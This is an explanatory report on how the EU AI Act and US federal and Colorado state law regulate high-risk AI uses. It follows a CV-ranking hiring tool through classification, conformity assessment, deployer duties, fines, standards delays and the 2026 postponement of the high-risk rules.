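# How the United States and the European Union Regulate High-Risk Uses of AI, and Whether Their Differences Will Last

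## What counts as a high-risk use of AI, and two ways to regulate it

A high-risk use of artificial intelligence (AI) is one where a mistake or bias in the software can seriously harm a person's health, safety or basic rights. Employers use AI to rank job applicants, banks use it to score borrowers, and hospitals use it to read scans. The European Union (EU) regulates uses like these mainly through one statute, the AI Act, and companies will have to meet many of its duties before they can sell a product. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Federal agencies apply older laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product safety, and several states have passed their own AI laws. A company that sells in both markets works under both systems, which were still changing in 2026.

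### Risky uses and powerful models

A legislature can regulate what people do with AI, or it can regulate the underlying models, the trained programs on which developers build finished products. The risk of a use depends less on the model's capability than one might expect. A tool that ranks CVs may run on fairly simple statistics and still lead an employer to reject a qualified applicant. Someone may use one of the world's most capable large language models, the type of program behind chatbots, only for help with spelling.

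EU law applies the term "high-risk" to uses of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists examples on its *AI Act* page, including CV-sorting software, credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The high-risk tier falls between uses that are banned and uses that carry lighter disclosure duties. For software like the CV sorter, the classification depends on its "intended purpose". The Commission's *Article 3* text defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales material, so a vendor's brochure can help determine which rules apply.

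The argument for regulating uses is that harm depends heavily on the setting. The Commission believes most AI systems pose little or no risk, and a law that regulates specific uses can leave those systems alone. But a list of uses becomes outdated, and a general model can end up in thousands of settings that legislators didn't think to list.

Regulating the model itself catches problems earlier. A flaw in a widely used model passes into every product that other firms build on it, and the firm that trained the model is often the only one able to examine it properly. Some dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, have little to do with whether anyone uses the model in hiring or lending. So the Act has separate rules for the "general-purpose AI model", one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many systems. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689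 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, notes that the first draft did not cover such models and links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

Legislators who target models have mostly identified the powerful ones by the amount of computation used to train them. *Patchwork vs Framework*, a comparison by the practising lawyers Bowen and Lölfing, reports that the EU's extra duties start at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶, ten times as many. Computation is easy to count, but it is a rough measure of danger, and it doesn't show whether a particular bank or employer is treating people fairly.

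Whether the EU treats an AI system as high-risk depends on the use it is sold for. The same ranking code would be high-risk if a vendor sold it for recruitment but not if the vendor sold it for sorting a museum's catalogue. Bowen and Lölfing write that the United States regulates the marketplace while the EU regulates the technology, which is only half right for high-risk uses. The two differ more sharply in when the duties start.

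### Before the sale or after the harm

Under ex ante regulation, a company must meet requirements before it sells or uses a product. Under ex post regulation, the company may sell or use the product first, and regulators, courts or injured people hold it accountable if it breaks a rule or does harm.

The AI Act's high-risk rules are largely ex ante, meaning that they apply before a system is sold or used. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and then apply the CE mark also used on toys and appliances. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. US law on the same uses is mostly ex post. An employer may buy a tool that ranks job applicants without any prior check, and faces an investigation or a lawsuit if the tool leads to unlawful discrimination.

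Ex post regulation lets products reach customers quickly and concentrates official effort on harm that has occurred. Its weakness is that somebody has to notice the harm. A rejected job applicant rarely sees their own ranking, let alone other people's, and the Commission cites hiring as a decision where it can be hard to tell whether the software unfairly disadvantaged someone. Checks before sale don't rely on the victim finding out, but they require a good deal to be ready on time, including technical standards to check against and national authorities to supervise the work. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council conceded that delays in both had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

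Bowen and Lölfing describe the EU's risk tiers as controlling access to the market and the American ones as triggering enforcement afterwards. This is broadly accurate, but there are exceptions on both sides. EU providers must keep monitoring their systems after sale, and authorities can fine them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices, including some that contain AI, before doctors can use them.

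Lawmakers also choose between horizontal law, which covers a technology across all industries, and sectoral law, which deals with medicine, credit, employment and other fields in separate statutes. The AI Act is horizontal, while the United States regulates by sector at the federal level. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination at work, whether a manager or a program made the decision. A horizontal law leaves fewer gaps between industries, but sectoral regulators know their fields, which is useful because hospitals and banks have different problems.

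The EU's AI Act is both horizontal and ex ante, but a horizontal law does not have to be ex ante. Colorado's new AI law covers seven areas, from schooling to insurance, and does not require approval before sale. Sectoral regulation can also be ex ante, as when the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before they are sold. The EU's approach is not entirely fixed either, since the 2026 amendment removed AI in machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements and placed it under the EU's machinery law.

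### Who carries the duties, and who makes the rules

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The split follows what each party can know. The provider of a hiring tool knows what data went into it, while the employer that deploys it knows whether its recruiters read past the top five names.

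Colorado makes nearly the same distinction, using "developer" instead of "provider", but it differs on tools built for internal use. An EU employer that builds a ranking tool purely for its own recruitment is both a provider and a deployer. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company that builds a tool for internal purposes and does not offer it to others is not a developer.

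The United States also divides the power to make rules. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including power over commerce between the states, and leaves the rest to the states, which write much of the law on consumer protection, insurance and employment. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails, which lawyers call pre-emption. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an order alone cannot repeal a state law. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026 and had repeatedly declined to override state laws, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), an AFP news report, so state rules were taking effect around the country.

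An EU regulation, by contrast, applies directly in all 27 member states and overrides conflicting national rules, although national authorities do much of the enforcement. Employers in Munich and Madrid are therefore subject to the same AI statute, unlike employers in Denver and Dallas.

### From the 2021 proposal to January 2025

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its announcement, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), presented the act as the first legal framework on AI anywhere. The proposal came a year and a half before ChatGPT, which helps to explain why it dealt with uses of AI.

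American federal policy took shape mostly in 2023, and most of it was voluntary. In January the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for organisations to find and handle AI risks. In July the White House announced safety commitments by seven leading AI companies, which were not legally binding either. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. The requirement did not directly protect people such as job applicants whose CVs a program had ranked.

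The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and the high-risk rules were to apply two years later at the earliest. Under American practice, "entered into force" might suggest that companies had to comply from that day.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after it was issued, through Executive Order 14148, according to The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Another order that month turned federal policy towards faster innovation and American leadership in AI. Trump needed only his own signature to revoke Biden's order, whereas changing the AI Act requires a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states' governments. In July 2026, after about eight months of negotiation, they postponed the start of the high-risk rules for hiring tools from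 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but kept the duties in the law.

### One hiring tool, two employers

To illustrate these differences, suppose that an American software company sells the same CV-ranking tool to an employer in Germany and another in Colorado. The tool scores each applicant by comparing their CV with the job description and records of past hiring, then shortlists the highest scorers. Recruiters may overrule it. Suppose also that both employers favoured men in past hiring, so the tool may have learned to give women lower scores.

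In Germany the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance describes a very similar tool and classifies it as high-risk. The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its rankings are still a primary input to the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is not subject to the high-risk rules, because it doesn't influence who gets the job. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, part of the Act's preamble, the Act covers recruitment systems because they can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers. A vendor that first brings a ranking tool like this one to the EU market after the rules start in December 2027 will have to complete its conformity assessment before the German employer can buy it.

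Colorado's 2024 AI Act used the term "high-risk", but its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, does not. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is software whose output helps to decide something about a person, when it materially influences a "consequential decision" about matters such as a job, a home or a loan. For example, the law covers software that ranks job applicants if the ranking is more than a trivial factor in who gets hired.

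The vendor, here the developer, can sell the tool to the Colorado employer without first passing an assessment. It must give the employer documents on the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data behind it. The employer must tell applicants about the tool before relying on it. If the employer rejects someone, it has thirty days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and request a review by a human with authority to change the outcome, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

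These duties cover decisions from 1 January 2027. That date was not quite certain when the governor signed the bill, because a pending legal challenge by the AI developer x.AI could delay it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). State and federal discrimination law applies to the Colorado employer in any case.

### Three senses of divergence

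People who argue over whether the US and EU are drifting apart on AI are often comparing different things. Some compare what the laws say about who has a duty, when it starts and what the penalty is. Others compare how vendors design and test their products and how customers use them. One could also compare the protection people get, such as whether a rejected applicant can learn what happened, contest it and obtain a remedy. Legal texts are the easiest to compare because anyone can read them. Evidence about company practice is usually internal, and protection depends on things no statute can guarantee, such as an attorney general with enough staff.

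Legal convergence means that the laws themselves become alike, while practical convergence means that companies behave alike under different laws. The CV-ranking tool shows how the second can happen without the first. The vendor might decide that two versions are not worth the trouble, build one to EU requirements and sell it everywhere. The EU and Colorado statutes would remain as different as before, but company practice would differ much less. Bowen and Lölfing consider an EU baseline, with American state duties added, often more efficient for firms that place high-risk systems on the EU market.

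The woman applying in Colorado would probably benefit from the vendor's decision, because the tool that ranks her would have undergone bias checks that her state does not require. But she would have no right to those checks. If the vendor later dropped them from its American version to save money, Colorado's attorney general could not penalise it for skipping an EU assessment.

If neither start date moves, then for eleven months of 2027 the Colorado applicant will have a legal right to notice, an explanation and a chance of human review, while the German applicant waits for the EU's high-risk rules to apply, even though the EU law is more demanding on paper. In the meantime, German and EU law already forbid discrimination in hiring. EU data protection law also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, although it is debatable whether that covers a ranking that a recruiter looks over.

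## How EU law classifies and controls high-risk AI systems

Providers classify their own systems, and no authority notifies them that the high-risk rules apply. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool must therefore determine whether its software counts as AI, whether the Act bans what the software does, and whether the software qualifies as high-risk by either of two routes. The vendor risks a fine if it is careless, or unnecessary compliance costs if it is overcautious.

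The most detailed guidance available is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators will probably still rely on the guidelines, so a vendor that departs from them would want a good reason.

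### AI systems and banned practices

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The inference requirement excludes a program that simply follows a recruiter's rule to reject every applicant without a driving licence. The CV-ranking tool qualifies because it learns from past hiring what a promising applicant looks like. A rule written by a person can be as unfair as a learned one, but an applicant harmed by it has to rely on discrimination law.

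The vendor then checks the list of banned practices. By the European Commission's count there are nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
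- live remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live identification to search for victims of certain crimes, and an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The last took effect on 2 December 2026 under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company breaks it by selling a system intended to produce the images it covers, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maker of an ordinary image generator therefore has to build reasonable safeguards, but does not break the law every time a determined user gets round them.

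Ranking CVs is not on the list of banned practices. If the vendor added a feature that inferred nervousness from applicants' faces in video interviews, the ban on workplace emotion recognition would probably cover it, and testing would not make it legal. The European Commission treats typing rhythm as biometric data but not the wording of a typed text, so a feature that inferred enthusiasm from the wording of a cover letter would probably fall outside the ban and be classed as high-risk.

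### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) sets out one way an AI system can be classified as high-risk, based on EU product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant laws, which cover toys, lifts, medical devices, cars, aircraft and other products. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a conformity assessment by an outside body.

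A safety component either protects people and property or would endanger them if it failed. The European Commission gives the example of software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. If a fault could produce carbon monoxide, the software is a safety component. Software that sets the heating to match a family's habits is not, because a fault would only leave the home cold for an evening or raise the bill. The July amendment added a similar distinction to the Act.

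Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it follows official European standards in full. The Commission considers the AI high-risk even then, because the law has singled out the product for stricter scrutiny. The Parliament and Council confirmed in July that the high-risk label alone does not require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor, as long as the standards it follows also cover the AI Act's requirements.

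Existing product assessments cover the AI requirements for toys, lifts and medical devices. For cars, aircraft and now machinery, the requirements have to be introduced through the sector's own legislation. The rules for AI in all these regulated products start in August 2028.

### The eight areas of Annex III

The CV-ranking tool is not part of a regulated product, so the vendor checks Article 6(2) and Annex III, which cover standalone software. Annex III gives a closed list of uses in each of eight areas.

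| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions where the Act permits it |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions; marking work; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Selecting applicants; promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour; monitoring staff |
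| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scores; pricing life and health insurance; ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Weighing the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

Being used in one of these areas does not make a system high-risk unless its purpose matches a listed use. The list includes scoring a person for a loan but not scoring a company from its balance sheet. The European Commission would exclude company scoring even when the assessment also covers the owner who backs the loan. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not listed either, but it would be high-risk if it also checked the face against a criminal database.

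The European Commission interprets recruitment broadly to include using software to determine who sees a job advertisement, search professional networks for candidates, or rank self-employed tradespeople on an online platform. Classification also depends on who uses the software. According to the Commission's employment examples, a program that an employment agency uses to rank jobseekers is high-risk, but one that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not. Both compare CVs with job descriptions, but only the agency's program affects which candidates the agency puts forward.

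The Commission can add uses to Annex III or remove them without a new statute, if the Act's conditions allow it and neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. It must review the list every year.

### Intended purpose and general assistants

The intended purpose of a product with a single use is easy to identify. A general office assistant built on a large language model is harder to classify, because it can rank CVs quite well even though its maker may never have mentioned hiring.

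Under the European Commission's draft, if the maker presents a multi-purpose assistant as suitable for practically anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and easy to foresee. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service does not help a maker whose demonstration video shows a recruiter shortlisting applicants with it. Any exclusions must be clear, specific and consistent across all the maker's materials.

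An employer can also become a provider without writing any code if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, if the German employer replaced its CV-ranking tool with an AI office assistant and used that to rank CVs, although the assistant's maker had clearly excluded hiring, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have the same obligations as the vendor in the original example. The maker would not have to give the employer its technical documentation, because the amended Act exempts companies that have clearly specified that their systems must not be turned into high-risk ones.

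These rules give makers of general AI assistants a strong reason to exclude hiring from their permitted uses wherever they can. Some employers will use the assistants for hiring anyway, and the legal burden then falls on them, though they are usually much less able to test the software than the companies that built it.

### Four exemptions, none of them for profiling

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. These exemptions assume that such software does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants regulators to read them narrowly because they remove protection.

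In hiring, the European Commission would exempt from the high-risk category software that organises CVs into a searchable database and software that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. (The CV example describes a procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory ones, a slip that the final version may correct.) Software that scores or ranks applicants would remain high-risk, even if a recruiter had to approve each result. Splitting it into modules that each look harmless would not change this, because the Commission would judge their combined output.

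The vendor of the CV-ranking tool cannot use any of the exemptions, because they do not apply to systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. The tool profiles every applicant it scores, because it uses their personal data to predict how well they would suit a job.

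A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, however little a recruiter relies on its score. This rule probably covers some harmless software, but it means regulators don't have to argue case by case over how much influence a score had. It can also produce odd results. A program that searches anonymised past hiring records for signs of bias is exempt. If it also evaluates the individual recruiters who made the decisions, it profiles them and becomes high-risk, even though its purpose is to find discrimination.

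A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before the sale and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database before they sign a contract. National authorities can ask for the written reasons at any time, and they can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### Disclosure duties and everything else

Article 50 imposes disclosure duties for some AI systems outside the high-risk tier. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake generally has to label it. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the postponement did not cover these duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already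 on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking the output.

Article 50 can apply on top of the high-risk rules. If the vendor added a chatbot to its tool to answer applicants' questions, applicants would need to know they were talking to software.

The Act imposes no specific duties on most other software, such as spam filters. Companies that provide or use any AI system must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but since July the Act has made clear that they need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

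### What the vendor must build and document

If the vendor's tool is high-risk, the tool and its paperwork must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Most of these requirements are things a careful developer would do anyway, and they leave a lot to judgement.

The vendor's first duty is to manage risk for as long as the tool is on the market. It must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse it could reasonably expect. For example, the tool may have picked up a bias against women from past hiring, or a recruiter with 900 applications may misuse it by never opening any below the top twenty. The vendor must reduce such risks, through the design where possible, and test whether its measures worked.

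The data rules address the source of the first problem. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The vendor must look for bias in the data and correct it. Deleting the gender column rarely removes the bias, because other details, such as membership of a women's football club or a gap of a year or two in employment, can also indicate gender.

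Comparing the scores of men and women is fairly straightforward under EU data protection law, but ethnicity and health belong to "special categories" of data that companies can rarely use. A vendor could therefore be unable to test for bias that it had to remove. The European Parliament and Council allow providers to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would suffice. The vendor must restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else and delete it once it has corrected the bias. In July the Parliament and Council extended a similar permission to deployers, without requiring them to use it.

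The vendor must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the tool complies, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. The tool must log events automatically so that people can trace problems later. The vendor must also give the employer instructions that explain what the tool is for, how accurate it is, where it tends to fail and how to supervise it.

The vendor must design the tool so that people can oversee it. Recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, ignore its score and stop using it, and the vendor must consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestions. A screen that showed only "34 out of 100" beside an applicant's name would probably fail this requirement, because a recruiter could overrule the score but would have no grounds for doing so.

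The tool must also be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between men's and women's scores. One number could hardly suit both a CV ranker and a program that reads X-rays, but without one the vendor can't be sure how large a gap the Act allows.

The company itself must also have a quality management system, meaning written procedures, scaled to its size, for design, testing, data and complaints. It must keep its documentation for ten years. Because the company is American, it must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

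### Self-assessment and the role of standards

The vendor of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no official or outside auditor needs to examine the tool before an employer buys it. The vendor's staff check the quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that the tool's design and monitoring match the documentation. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. If the vendor later modifies the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

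The same is true in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including credit, education and policing, but not in biometrics. A provider of facial identification software must use a notified body, which is a testing organisation designated by a member state, unless the provider applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications in full. The Parliament and Council's list of the types of system for which countries can designate these bodies includes regulated products and biometrics but omits the other seven areas.

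According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment, at least for an initial phase, because professional certifiers had experience of product safety and the risks here were of a different kind. This reasoning has some merit, since a lift inspector has no special insight into whether a ranking of job applicants is fair to women. But the limit means that the EU's "ex ante" control of hiring software amounts to a signed statement from the seller. The statement has legal weight, and the seller must be able to produce the evidence behind it if an authority asks. How much this protects applicants will depend heavily on how often authorities request that evidence.

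Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something a company can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance by other means has to persuade the authority that its method was good enough.

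By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's research service, and the rest were still in development. That standard covers quality management, so the vendor could use it to show that its procedures are in order, but not that its rankings are fair. Until the other standards appear, a vendor has to decide for itself what most of the requirements demand and whether it has met them.

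### What the employer must do

The German employer, as deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they suit the tool's purpose. An employer that enters an outdated job description is partly responsible for the poor ranking that results. It must also monitor the tool's performance, report serious problems and keep the logs for at least six months.

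The employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If existing staff apply for promotion through the tool, the employer must inform them and their representatives before it starts using the tool. A rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harmed her rights. Unlike Colorado's law, the AI Act sets no deadline for this explanation and gives no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. EU data protection law does provide that right for some fully automated decisions.

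Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. In it, they describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm might follow, who will supervise it and how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for personal credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private manufacturer using the CV-ranking tool would normally be exempt, but a public university would have to do the assessment, so applicants rejected by the same software could have different protection.

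In November 2026 the Commission asked for feedback by 15 January 2027 on a draft template for these assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU's AI Office wrote the draft with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the national authority. The Commission also plans to turn the template into an automated online tool. Under the July amendment, deployers can reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires for risky processing. This will save work, but it could also encourage organisations to paste in an old privacy assessment that barely covers discrimination.

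### Monitoring, incidents and fines

The vendor's duties continue after the sale. It must follow a monitoring plan to collect information on how the tool performs in use, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027. The vendor must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within fifteen days of learning of them. A serious incident can be an injury or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the vendor discovered that its tool had been marking women down at several employers, it would probably have to report this.

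National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, but the AI Office in Brussels is responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. A large AI company selling a hiring tool based on its own language model would therefore answer to the AI Office, while the smaller vendor in this example would answer to a German authority.

Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?* by the compliance firm Glacis. For banned practices the maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. For a high-risk system, a group with €2 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small vendor with €20 million in turnover up to €600,000. The July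 amendment extended the lower limit to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

An applicant can complain to the authority, but the AI Act gives her no right to compensation. She would have to seek it under German discrimination law, possibly using records that the AI Act requires the vendor and employer to keep.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system placed on the EU market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could in principle keep using an unchanged older tool indefinitely, but few software vendors go long without changing their products.

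### How many systems are high-risk, and what compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it assumed in its impact assessment that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Initiative, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tested this assumption in 2023 by classifying 106 systems from different business functions under a draft of the law. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, but could not confidently classify the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

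The two estimates conflict less than critics of the Act have suggested. AppliedAI chose its systems to cover a range of company departments, including personnel, and the sample did not represent the whole market. A count that included every spam filter and film recommender would give a much lower share of high-risk systems. The finding about uncertainty is more useful, because a company that cannot classify its system may pay lawyers or abandon the product even if the system is exempt. The Commission's 2026 examples would settle many doubtful cases in employment.

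The Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, and the deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The supporting study estimated the staff time each duty would take and multiplied it by a standard wage. It put the cost of a new quality management system at between €193,000 and €330,000. This cost falls on companies that don't already have one, and the burden is greatest for small firms.

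The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study, objected that critics had applied its worst-case overhead of 17 per cent far too widely. They said the figure covered only high-risk systems at companies that did none of the required work already. The objection is sound, but the study's own figures were estimates of the cost of requirements for which nobody had yet written standards.

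*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This is well above the 2021 figures, though the two estimates may not include the same costs. All of these numbers are forecasts, since no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules.

The cost per system is also a poor guide to the cost per user. If the vendor spent €40,400 on compliance and sold its tool to 200 employers, the cost would be about €200 per employer. An employer that built a similar tool for its own recruitment would bear the whole cost and have the deployer's duties as well.

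## Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

In August 2026, when the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start, no harmonised standard for them had legal effect. A company selling a CV-ranking tool would have had to declare that its training data were "sufficiently representative" without an official test for meeting that requirement. Some countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would check such declarations, and the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still a draft. The European Parliament and the member states' governments postponed the rules and changed some of them in the same law.

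### Standards for an unfinished law

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the text that the standards were supposed to explain. The final Act appeared in July 2024, nine months before the committee's deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and the committee missed the new deadline too, according to the European Parliament's research service.

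Adam Leon Smith, in a newsletter that correctly predicted there would probably be no standards before 2026, blames the delay on the standards' complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus. AI is also unusually hard to standardise. An engineer can test a lift cable with a known weight and expect the next cable from the same factory to behave much the same. According to Galisai (2026), a white paper on the technical basis of the standards, AI systems can behave unpredictably, depend heavily on their data and change over their lifetime, and methods for evaluating them are immature. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants could treat women fairly among one employer's applicants and unfairly among another's.

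Galisai proposes that general standards should define the process and the evidence, and that separate documents for each sector should set the thresholds. If the standards bodies take that approach, the vendor won't be able to determine from the general standards alone how large a gap between men's and women's scores is too large.

In 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on any draft AI standard that did well in public consultation. Comments from the consultation would wait for the next edition, so companies could end up building to a first edition with known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the change as exceptional and temporary.

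The first standard to complete the approval process was EN 18286, which covers quality management for AI providers in any sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A finished standard takes effect only after the European Commission has reviewed it positively.

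The other standards were at earlier stages. The table combines the 10 July status list in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with an undated factsheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

| Subject of the standard | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
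| Cybersecurity | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | Consultation finished, new vote to follow |
| Bias | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
| Transparency | In development |
| Human oversight | In development |

The drafts on bias and data, which matter most to the hiring vendor, had not reached public consultation in July. All the standards except the one on quality management were still in development in late October. Even a finished draft can move slowly. The committee completed its risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The public consultation closed more than seven months later.

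### Missing authorities and late guidance

The Act also required each member state to appoint authorities to supervise AI systems and to approve the outside bodies that assess some of them. In early 2026, several states had still not named their enforcement bodies, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The Commission also missed its 2 February deadline for guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, because officials wanted more time to work through comments from companies and other groups. The draft appeared on 19 May, about eleven weeks before the rules were due to start.

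The vendor would still have had to meet its duties, because a provider can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard and the law applies even where an authority is missing. But the vendor would have had to guess what the requirements meant, pay for the work, and perhaps pay again if the standards later differed from its guess. The European Parliament and Council cited the risk of significantly higher costs as a reason for the delay.

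The shortage of outside assessors was a problem for manufacturers of products such as medical devices, but not for the hiring vendor, which assesses its own tool. The amended Act lets assessors already approved under certain product laws also check the AI requirements if they have shown the necessary competence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

### From a movable date to fixed ones

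On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a bill that amends several laws at once. Under the proposal, the rules for Annex III uses such as hiring would have started six months after the Commission decided that standards or other support were ready, and the rules for AI in regulated products twelve months after. Without such a decision, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

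The arrangement was meant to keep companies from having to comply before they had the means to do so, but nobody could plan around it. The vendor might have waited a year for the Commission's decision and then had six months to rebuild a dataset. The arrangement could also have given companies helping to write the standards a reason to work slowly.

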